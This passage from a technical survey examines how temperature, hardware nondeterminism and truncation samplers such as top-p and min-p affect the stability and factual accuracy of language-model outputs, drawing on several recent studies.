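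The questions were deliberately hard, since judges had disagreed about every case, so models would probably be more stable on routine ones. But the instability was largely specific to each model. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, though this is about twice the 11 or 12 we would expect if their instability were unrelated.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, which always runs at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions. It gave both verdicts on 14 of them (28%). With so few questions, the true figure could be from 16% to 40%, but o1 was probably more stable at temperature 1 than GPT-4o was at temperature zero. A model run at a lower temperature therefore does not necessarily give more stable verdicts than a different model run at a higher one.

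### Reasoning models on twelve configurations

Outsiders can't see what changes between two requests to a closed service. Yuan and colleagues controlled the changes by running four open-weight models on their own machines. They used two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, which makes 12 configurations, and tested each in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows results for greedy decoding on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first three columns of figures give the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The last gives the average standard deviation of reply length in BF16.

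| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but this is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations is larger. On the six configurations with A100 GPUs, the Qwen-based reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, or 36.67% to 53.33%. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. In FP32, the model solved 13 problems on all six configurations, which is no higher than a typical BF16 score.

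The two ordinary models varied less, partly because their replies were much shorter. They also solved few of the problems (about 11% and 4% in separate tests with random sampling), so they had few correct answers that could turn wrong.

With the Qwen-based reasoning model in BF16, the replies to every AIME problem differed across the 12 configurations, first diverging after about 46 tokens on average. In FP16 the average was about 430 tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 99.6% of the replies differed in BF16. For FP32 the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another, both far lower.

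Although nearly all the MATH500 outputs differed, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.04 points. Many of the differences did not affect the final answer, and across 500 problems, gains and losses in correct answers tend to cancel out.

Averaging over many random samples also gave a steadier score than a single greedy run. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 replies per AIME problem from the Qwen-based model at a temperature of 0.7, the model's average accuracy in BF16 was between 54.17% and 55.16% on all six A100 configurations. This method takes 64 times as many replies, and it measures the accuracy of sampled replies rather than greedy ones.

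### How averages hide changing answers

In a large study of questions about documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) compared seven open-weight models on two types of GPU, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, running each configuration eight times. At temperature zero, average accuracy differed between the GPUs by only 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points. Roig concluded that the choice of hardware does not meaningfully affect evaluation results.

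This conclusion is about average accuracy, and Roig does not report how often individual answers agreed. Qwen3-235B, for example, got 89.26% right on the H200 and 90.20% on the MI300X, so it was wrong on 10.74% and 9.80% of questions. With those averages, the share of answers that changed between right and wrong could be anywhere from 0.94%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 20.54%, if they were on entirely different questions.

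A model's average score becomes more stable as a test gets longer, even if its individual answers don't. Suppose that, on a test of any length, 44% of its answers are right half the time, independently of one another, and the rest never change. The standard deviation of its score is then 3.3 percentage points on a test with 100 questions, but only 0.33 on one with 10,000.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found something similar with GPT-5. The success rate was close to 96% in all three runs of the same task. But the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the 43 software requirements, and even for those 33, the test cases may have differed. Users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, so sampling probably caused some of this variation.

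The fabrication rates that Roig measured varied more than accuracy did. A fabrication rate is the share of questions about missing information that a model answered anyway. The rates differed by up to 2.58 points between the two types of GPU. On two servers with the same type of GPU, Qwen3-235B had rates of 24.01% and 21.63%, a gap of 2.38 points. Someone who tested each model on only one server might mistake a gap of that size for a difference between models.

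DeepSeek V3.1 was the one exception to the general agreement. It was 2 to 3 points more accurate on the H200 when the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens. At temperature zero, its fabrication rate was 6.35% on the H200 and 14.38% on the MI300X. Roig suspects the software caused the difference, because the servers ran versions of vLLM about two months apart. If so, an evaluator who reports the GPU but not the software version could leave out the more important detail.

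### Which probabilities change

An evaluator can use token probabilities to predict where answers might change. *Beyond Reproducibility* measured these probabilities over 50 runs of each test question, with different questions alongside it in the batch. The study covered four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, run in BF16 on four types of GPU. It compared runs only up to the first point where their texts differed, so that the probabilities being compared had the same context.

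The probabilities varied most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the abstract gives 0.1 to 0.9), and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The results were similar for all four models and all four types of GPU. Model size had little effect in a further test of Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The logits themselves varied by about the same amount everywhere. The difference comes from softmax. If only two tokens are possible and the margin between them is m, the leading token has probability

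$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dm} = p(1-p)$$

The slope p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. If rounding raises the margin by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.8 by about 1.6 points, and one of 0.99 by about 0.1 points.

A token's probability can change noticeably without affecting greedy decoding. If the top token has a probability of 0.7, no other token can have more than 0.3, so a shift of one or two percentage points won't change which token is chosen.

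*Beyond Reproducibility* suggests that researchers may be able to estimate the effect of nondeterminism from the token probabilities of a single run. For example, an evaluator with access to these probabilities could mark every step where the top two tokens are nearly tied. The text might change at those steps, but the evaluator would still have to generate the alternative continuations to find out whether the answer would change too.

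*Beyond Reproducibility* also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found less. It kept the GPU the same and changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU setups at each batch size. Neither result shows that any one batch size is generally safe.

### Background temperature

It would be convenient to express all this variation as one number. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. If T_n(I) is that equivalent temperature under operating conditions I, such as a particular batch size and type of hardware, the background temperature is its average over those conditions:

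$$T_{bg} = \mathbb{E}_I[T_n(I)]$$

Since no ideal system is available, the researchers used a small model on their own equipment as a reference. They had SmolLM3-3B answer 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 32 times each at a range of temperatures. For each question, they recorded the share of replies identical to the most common one. They then sent the same questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times each at temperature zero, and found that its distribution of shares was most similar to the reference model's at temperature 0.05.

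With Llama-3.2-3B as the reference, the best match for the same gpt-4.1-nano replies was 0.10, so Messina and Scotta report the average, 0.075. They tested three other models the same way.

| Model | SmolLM3 as reference | Llama as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

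Messina and Scotta present these as pilot estimates, and the numbers are too uncertain to rank the models. Changing only the reference doubled the estimate for gpt-4.1-nano, a much bigger difference than the one between gpt-4.1-nano and gemini-2.0-flash.

The replies were also limited to 32 tokens. In the Feynman experiment, the replies did not differ until after the 102nd token, so a 32-token limit would have given that system a background temperature of zero. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 therefore shows that the openings of its replies were stable, but full-length replies might still differ.

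Messina and Scotta used only 30 questions for every model except gpt-4.1-nano. Even if those had been a random sample, finding no variation in them would be compatible with variation in up to about 10% of all questions. Messina and Scotta measured similarity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 30 questions on each side, chance alone can easily produce distances up to about 0.35. In the larger test of gpt-4.1-nano, the distances for all listed reference temperatures from 0.03 to 0.08 were within that range, so 30 questions would not reliably separate them.

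The paper's formal model also mistakenly treats temperature zero as leaving the token probabilities unchanged, which is what T=1 does. In a correct version, numerical noise would change the probabilities slightly, and greedy decoding would then pick the top token under the changed probabilities. The mistake doesn't affect the estimates, because they come from comparing actual replies.

Rounding also differs from a low temperature in which tokens it can change. Suppose two tokens have a margin of 0.1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.075 would pick the less likely one about 21% of the time. But in the FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, rounding changed the margin by at most 0.086, which is too little to reverse these two tokens. A system could repeat whole replies as often as the reference model does and still vary on quite different questions. An evaluator therefore can't use the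 background temperature to determine whether a particular answer is stable, and still has to repeat the question.

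## Choosing a temperature: effects on factual accuracy

In most tests, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 changes accuracy by only a few percentage points, and whether accuracy rises or falls varies. Many users still set the temperature to zero whenever facts matter because they assume that greedy decoding gives more true answers than sampling. If it did, evaluators would have a practical reason to prefer it, whatever philosophers decide about assertion. Some developers now advise against low temperatures, and others have removed the temperature setting.

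### When a lower temperature helps

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, each one token long, and the right one has probability p at T=1. By the conversion formula given earlier, lowering T moves this probability towards 1 if p is above one half and towards 0 if p is below one half. The model therefore answers correctly more often if the right answer was already the more likely one, and less often if the wrong answer was.

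Temperature's effect on a test score depends on the mix of questions. On a hypothetical history test, the right answer has a probability of 0.7 for 60% of the questions and 0.2 for the other 40%. Sampling at T=1 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Greedy decoding scores 60%, because it gets all of the first group right and none of the second, where a wrong answer is more likely. On a hypothetical chemistry test, the right answer has a probability of 0.45 for half the questions and 0.9 for the other half. Sampling at T=1 gives an expected score of 67.5%, but greedy decoding scores only 50%, because it misses every question in the first half, where a wrong answer is slightly more likely.

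| Temperature | History test | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.6% | 61.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 53.0% | 69.4% |
| 0.25 | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| approaching 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% |

On the chemistry test, the best of these temperatures is 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.99 on the easy questions and lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.40 on the near-ties. Lowering it further to 0 adds just 0.01 on the easy questions, but makes the model answer every near-tie wrong. A study that compared only T=0 and T=1 would miss the best setting.

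The chemistry test requires a model with badly misleading probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.55 are right 55% of the time. On two-option questions where a calibrated model's leading answer has a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding is right 55% of the time. Sampling is right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%. If the leading answer has probability c, the advantage of greedy decoding is

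$$c - \left(c^2 + (1-c)^2\right) = (2c-1)(1-c)$$

which is never negative when c is between 0.5 and 1. On the chemistry test, however, every answer with a probability of 0.55 is wrong. This could happen with trick questions or popular misconceptions, where the training text favours a false answer.

There is a theoretical case for greedy decoding on short factual questions if the model is reasonably calibrated. The case is weaker for long replies, because the temperature affects every token and can change the reasoning that leads to the answer, or whether the reply ends.

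### Thirty-five models answering questions about documents

Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, tested temperature in the same study of document questions that produced the hardware results above. His software filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so every question had a known answer and no language model had to grade the replies. He gave 35 open-weight models about 32,000 tokens of documents, and also gave 26 of them 128,000 tokens and 11 of them 200,000. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times per setting. This produced 90 comparisons, one for each combination of model, document length and hardware tested.

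| Measure | T=0 was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 42 | 48 |

The counts in the last row don't support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination "for the majority of models". If the four temperature settings were interchangeable, each would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 22 or 23 of the 90 comparisons. T=0 had the lowest rate in 42, and the other three had it in 48 combined, an average of 16 each. Roig does not give separate counts for those three. To get less fabrication than at T=0, a user would have to know in advance which higher temperature to choose.

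One quarter may be too low a standard. If the fabrication rate rises or falls steadily with temperature, the best setting is at one end of the range, either 0 or 1. If both directions were equally likely, T=0 would be best in half of the comparisons, or 45. By that standard, its 42 wins don't suggest a preference either way. The 54 wins for overall accuracy would be weak evidence for T=0, since 90 coin tosses produce at least 54 heads about 4% of the time. Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence, because many of the comparisons involve the same model on different hardware or with longer documents.

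The number of wins also doesn't measure how much temperature affects accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. (Roig later calls this the median advantage of T=0, but it compares the best and worst settings, whichever they are.) The gap was much larger for a few models, including the small Llama 3.2 3B (8.77 points) and the very large Llama 3.1 405B (7.89 points). On questions that required combining several documents, it reached 11.87 points for one model. By comparison, the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

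Temperature had even less effect on fabrication. Roig lists each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting and its lowest rate at any setting on any hardware. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the two rates differ by less than half a percentage point for 24 of the 35 models. The largest difference is for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated answers to 53.0% of the questions about missing information at its most accurate setting and 49.5% at its lowest. Two servers with the same type of GPU differed by 2.38 points at the same temperature, so many of the 48 wins for higher temperatures could be noise.

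There are also individual cases where models fabricated more at a higher temperature. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 7.71% at T=0 and 9.79% at T=1.

### Replies that never end

Roig found a much clearer effect on runaway generation, in which a model keeps producing text until it reaches the length limit. The table shows the percentage of runaway replies for some of the worst-affected models.

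| Model | Document tokens | T=0 | T=0.4 | T=0.7 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The paper's headline figure, that runaway generation can be 48 times as frequent at T=0 as at T=1, comes from GLM 4.7. The ratio is large mainly because the model's rate at T=1 was close to zero. The difference between the rates at T=0 and T=1 was about 2.5 percentage points for GLM 4.7, compared with 12 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had a ratio of 6.9. In eight of the ten cases that Roig lists, the rate fell with every increase in temperature. With 32,000 tokens of documents, runaway generation was rare at any temperature.

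According to Roig, the pattern arises because greedy decoding always chooses a repeated phrase once it has become the most probable continuation, whereas sampling may pick something else. Suppose each token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, with a single alternative that would break the loop. Over 200 tokens, sampling at T=1 has an 87% chance of picking the alternative at least once. At T=0.5, the repeated token's probability rises to 0.9999, and that chance falls to about 2%.

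Greedy decoding sometimes produces no usable answer, which weakens the case for treating its output as the model's answer. At T=0, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable reply to about one question in seven when it had 128,000 tokens of documents. Roig thinks a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 is often the best compromise. He also suggests that penalising repeated tokens might prevent loops without raising the temperature, but he did not test this.

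### Why other studies disagree

Some researchers have found that raising the temperature greatly reduces accuracy. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on short factual questions. They sampled ten replies of at most five tokens per question at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and every set of questions. The smaller Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

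The way they selected the questions favours this result. For each model and dataset, they kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at T=0. Accuracy was therefore 100% at T=0 and could only stay the same or fall at higher temperatures. They left out the questions that the model got wrong at T=0, the only ones where a higher temperature could help.

On the imaginary chemistry test, the same procedure would keep only the questions where the right answer has a probability of 0.9. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy on those questions from 100% to 90%, but raises accuracy on the whole test from 50% to 67.5%. An evaluator who saw only the selected questions would therefore choose T=0, the worse setting for the whole test.

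The selection suits Fastowski and colleagues' aim of measuring how firmly a model holds facts that it gets right. They define a fact's breaking temperature as the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the sampled replies are correct. They also argue that a model which gives the right answer only at T=0 has not stored the fact robustly, and they describe the T=1 distribution as the model's "true knowledge representation". This reverses the common view that greedy decoding reveals a model's knowledge and sampling only adds noise.

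Their results also include temperatures well above 1, which few factual applications use. With only two possible answers, the more likely one keeps more than half the probability at any temperature. But a real vocabulary has thousands of tokens, and high temperatures raise the probabilities of all the unlikely ones. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally, a temperature of 2 lowers the right token's probability to about 0.09.

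| Temperature | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 |

In this example, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by another 81. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply over the full range from 0.2 to 2 even if temperature has little effect between 0 and 1.

More recently, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested four open-weight models at T=0 and T=1, keeping all other settings the same. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, and did not select questions by whether the model had answered them correctly. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. A reply counts as complete if it includes every documented answer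 and no wrong one, and as failed if it includes none of them or adds a wrong one.

| Model | Complete, T=0 | Complete, T=1 | Failed, T=0 | Failed, T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% |

The share of complete replies changed by at most 0.46 percentage points (five questions), and no change was statistically significant. Greedy decoding produced slightly fewer failed replies in three of the models and slightly more in Gemma.

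Individual answers could change even if the average stays steady, as in the hardware comparisons. The significance test that Pan and colleagues used compares how many answers improved with how many got worse, so it would not detect equal numbers of changes in both directions.

The other sampling settings may also have limited the difference. In their main tests, Pan and colleagues ran the Qwen and Gemma models with a top-p of 0.95 and with top-k, which restricts sampling to the k most probable tokens. If they kept these cut-offs in the temperature comparison, the decoder could not have drawn the least likely tokens at T=1. But GPT-OSS changed just as little, and in the main tests they ran it with a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens.

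Most older models show the same stability. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on medical questions at temperatures from 0 to 1. It scored how closely each reply matched a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a looser measure than accuracy. Scores for the three models fine-tuned to follow instructions moved by only about 0.01 or 0.02. The score for the fourth, the baseline Falcon-7B, fell from 0.604 at T=0 to 0.466 at T=1 on one of the two datasets.

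Fastowski and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Renze and Guven, who reported in 2024 that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy in problem-solving. Both results could be correct, because the two groups used different kinds of task and Fastowski and colleagues began with questions that the models already answered correctly.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the range of temperatures tested. Between 0 and 1, the average effect on short factual questions is usually small, while above 1 accuracy can collapse. Model size also matters, but it doesn't reliably predict how sensitive a model is to temperature. The small Llama models lost the most accuracy in the tests by Fastowski and colleagues, but in Roig's study Llama 3.1 405B was almost as sensitive as a model with 3 billion parameters. Across tasks, temperature had little effect on recalling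 obscure facts, more on combining several documents, and most on whether a model with a very long prompt finished its reply.

None of these studies identifies a temperature at which models are generally most truthful. Roig's counts for overall accuracy modestly favor greedy decoding on questions about documents. But an advantage of a point or two for an average model is a poor reason to treat a particular greedy answer as more authoritative than the sampled ones.

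### What developers recommend

For models that reason before they answer, several developers recommend sampling. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly advises users to keep the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that a lower setting may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* repeats the advice for business customers. This reverses the usual recommendation for factual work. Anyone who tests Gemini 3 at temperature zero is therefore judging it under conditions that Google says can make it perform worse.

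Yuan and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems provide some independent support for the warning. On the A100 configurations in BF16, their Qwen-based reasoning model was more accurate on average at a temperature of 0.7 than in its best greedy run. But the test had only 30 problems, and it covered mathematics rather than factual recall.

Developers of open-weight models also tend to recommend sampling. The developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two families of reasoning models from 2025, reportedly warn users against greedy decoding. Pan and colleagues say they followed each model's recommended settings in their main tests. They used a temperature of 1.0 for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and 0.6 for the OLMo models, but zero for Nemotron and Seed-OSS.

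Some providers offer a different control for how much a model reasons before it replies. The blog post *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) describes this as a limit on how long the model may work on a hidden draft. A higher level may improve the answer, but the draft can still vary between requests, so the conclusion can too.

### Models without a temperature setting

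OpenAI was early to remove users' control over temperature. Its reasoning model o1 always runs at temperature 1, and users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5. Google appears to be doing the same. Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that Google's migration guide calls temperature, top-p and top-k deprecated and says that these two models ignore them. An application could therefore keep requesting temperature zero without any effect on the output.

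Anthropic removed the controls in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but no longer both. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, doesn't support temperature, top-p or top-k. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, advises developers on its documentation page *Claude Opus 4.7* to leave the settings out and guide the model through the prompt instead.

The restriction continued in later models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the changes that could affect existing software and does not mention restoring these settings, so the restriction presumably still applies. Opus 5.5 users also cannot turn off reasoning, but they can choose an effort level, which controls how much reasoning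 the model does.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, accepts a temperature setting for Opus 4.7 but ignores it, without returning an error to show that the setting is unavailable. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who used such a service could unknowingly publish results labelled "temperature 0" that came from the provider's default sampling.

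Pan and colleagues state that they ran all the models they reached through an API (a programming interface to a company's servers) at temperature zero, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's documentation, which says that Anthropic's models have not supported the temperature setting since Opus 4.7. An intermediary may have discarded the setting, or the researchers may have described their usual configuration without noting the exceptions. Either way, readers can't assume that the published scores for these two models come from greedy decoding.

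Comparing versions also becomes harder. Suppose an evaluator tested Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero and then tested Opus 4.7 with its default settings. A change in accuracy could come from the new weights or from the change in decoding. To separate the two, the evaluator would have to rerun Opus 4.6 with its default settings while that model is still available.

A defender of greedy decoding could reply that removing the temperature control changes only what outsiders can find out. The network still computes logits, and one token has the highest score at each step. Apart from rounding effects, greedy decoding would therefore still produce a definite output, which Anthropic's staff could presumably check.

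This is true, but it gives up the main practical advantage of greedy output, that a second evaluator could repeat the test. If the greedy output defines the model's answer, only the developer can establish what that answer is. An outsider who claimed that the model's answer was false could not produce the evidence, and a developer who denied the claim would be relying on text that nobody else could obtain and no customer had received.

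An evaluator can sometimes infer the greedy output from repeated samples. If a model replies with one token and no reasoning, and answer A has a probability of 0.67 against 0.24 for B, then A will almost certainly be the most common of 100 replies. In principle, the evaluator could extend this to longer texts by finding the most common first token, then the most common second token among replies that begin with it, and so on. But few replies would still share the same beginning after a few dozen tokens, so the evaluator would run out of samples.

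Even this is impossible when the reasoning is hidden. Opus 5.5 reasons before every reply, and by default Anthropic does not return the text of that reasoning, so an outsider cannot see which tokens were most common. An outsider can still count the final answers, as majority voting does, but the count estimates which meaning the model expresses most often. That can differ from the greedy answer, as it did for the novelist's birthplace.

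Anyone with suitable hardware can still run an open-weight model with greedy decoding. An evaluator who defines a model's answer as its temperature-zero output can therefore apply that definition to Qwen3.6 but not to Claude Opus 5, so they cannot use it to compare the two.

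## Nucleus sampling and other cut-offs: effects on factual accuracy

Cut-offs such as top-p also make sampling more conservative, but they do so by making some tokens impossible while leaving the relative odds of the others unchanged. A low temperature instead shifts probability towards the most likely token and keeps every other token possible.

In the three-token example at T=1, a top-p cut-off of 0.9 excludes C but leaves A 2.7 times as likely as B. At T=0.5 with no cut-off, A is 7.4 times as likely as B, but C would still appear about 160 times in 10,000 replies. If B is the correct answer, the two settings move accuracy in opposite directions. The cut-off raises it from 24% to 27%, while the lower temperature halves it to 12%. If C is correct, the cut-off reduces accuracy to zero.

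The odds stay the same only among the tokens at a single step. Over several steps, a cut-off can change which complete reply is ahead, as in the example of the novelist's birthplace:

| Top-p (at T=1) | Springfield, Ohio | Boston | Springfield, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut-off) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the decoder drops "Illinois" as a first word, so it can produce only one of the two wordings of Springfield, Illinois. At 0.5, it also drops "Illinois" after "Springfield", so it can no longer produce Springfield, Illinois, the most probable of the three birthplaces.

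### Three rules on two distributions

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step. Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed, keeps a token v if its probability is at least a set fraction of the leading token's:

$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a confident distribution, in which the top five tokens have 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Suppose that 700 other tokens share the remaining 7% equally. In an invented flat distribution, 20 tokens have 4% each and 200 others have 0.1% each. The three rules keep these numbers of tokens:

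| Rule | Confident distribution | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k=40 | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p, p=0.9 | 3 | 120 |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | 1 | 20 |

Top-k includes 35 very unlikely tokens in the confident case. A smaller k would exclude them, but a k of 10 would also discard half of the equally good tokens in the flat case. *Beyond Tokens* describes this as a choice between gibberish and stifled creativity. Top-p adapts better, but in the flat case it includes 100 unlikely tokens to reach 90% total probability. Min-p keeps only the 20 good tokens in that case. In the confident case, its 8% threshold removes a token with a probability of 7%, which one user in 14 would otherwise have seen.

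### Temperature before or after the cut-off

A decoder that uses both a temperature and a cut-off must apply one of them first. According to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the programs Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies the cut-off first. At T=2, the order changes how many tokens survive in the confident distribution:

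| Rule | Temperature first | Cut-off first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k=40 | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p, p=0.9 | 620 | 3 |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | 5 | 1 |

With top-p, the leading token's final probability is 12% if temperature is applied before the cut-off and 67% if it is applied after. An evaluator could accurately describe both setups as "T=2, top-p 0.9".

Below T=1, the effect reverses. At T=0.5, applying temperature first raises the leading token's probability to 99%, so top-p keeps only that token and the step becomes greedy. If top-p comes first, three tokens remain, and the second most likely still has a 0.8% chance of being chosen.

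The order of temperature and truncation has less effect on min-p. When temperature comes first, a token survives if its logit is within T × ln(1/p_base) of the highest logit. With a p_base of 0.1, that distance is 2.3 at T=1 and 4.6 at T=2.

Roush and colleagues counted the tokens each cut-off rule kept while ten models generated text. With temperature applied first, raising it from T=1 to T=2 increased the median from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p and from 1 to 14 for min-p. They then selected the tokens at T=1 and applied the temperature afterwards. In this order, min-p text kept its quality up to T=3, whereas in the usual order it became nearly worthless. Top-p text recovered only partly, because top-p kept 73 tokens on average even at T=1.

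The order in which temperature and truncation are applied matters less at ordinary temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reversed the order for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points.

### Nucleus sampling against greedy decoding in 2022

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), an early study of factual errors, found that models made more of them with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding. The researchers tested five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. These models weren't trained to answer questions, so the researchers gave them 16,000 true or false sentences to continue, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath."

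Two measures compare the continuations with Wikipedia. The named-entity error is the share of names, dates and similar items in the text that are missing from the relevant article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from a Wikipedia sentence, as judged by another model. Repetition is the share of continuations that end in a repeated phrase. The table shows results for true prompts.

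| Model and method | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| 1.3 billion, top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 530 billion, greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 15.9% |
| 530 billion, top-p 0.9 | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.1% |

The named-entity error was higher with top-p than with greedy decoding at every model size. Lee and colleagues explain that a single unlucky token can make a sentence false, for example by changing Barack Obama's birth year from 1961 to 1962. This comparison shows that random sampling increased the error, but it doesn't include sampling from the full distribution. Without the cut-off, the error may well have been higher still.

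The measures are also rough. On 200 continuations, the named-entity error correlated at −0.77 with one researcher's factuality labels, but only at −0.46 with the majority label once the researchers added two paid annotators. The named-entity error also misses false statements that contain no names. For example, after the false prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", greedy decoding produced the same claim about eating too much red meat, then sugar, then fat.

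### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without its repetition. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but "a Lutheran minister" makes it false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p as each sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

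where λ sets how fast p shrinks and ω is a floor. With p=0.9, λ=0.5 and ω=0.3, the first three steps are

$$p_1 = \max\{0.3,\ 0.9\} = 0.9$$
$$p_2 = \max\{0.3,\ 0.45\} = 0.45$$
$$p_3 = \max\{0.3,\ 0.225\} = 0.3$$

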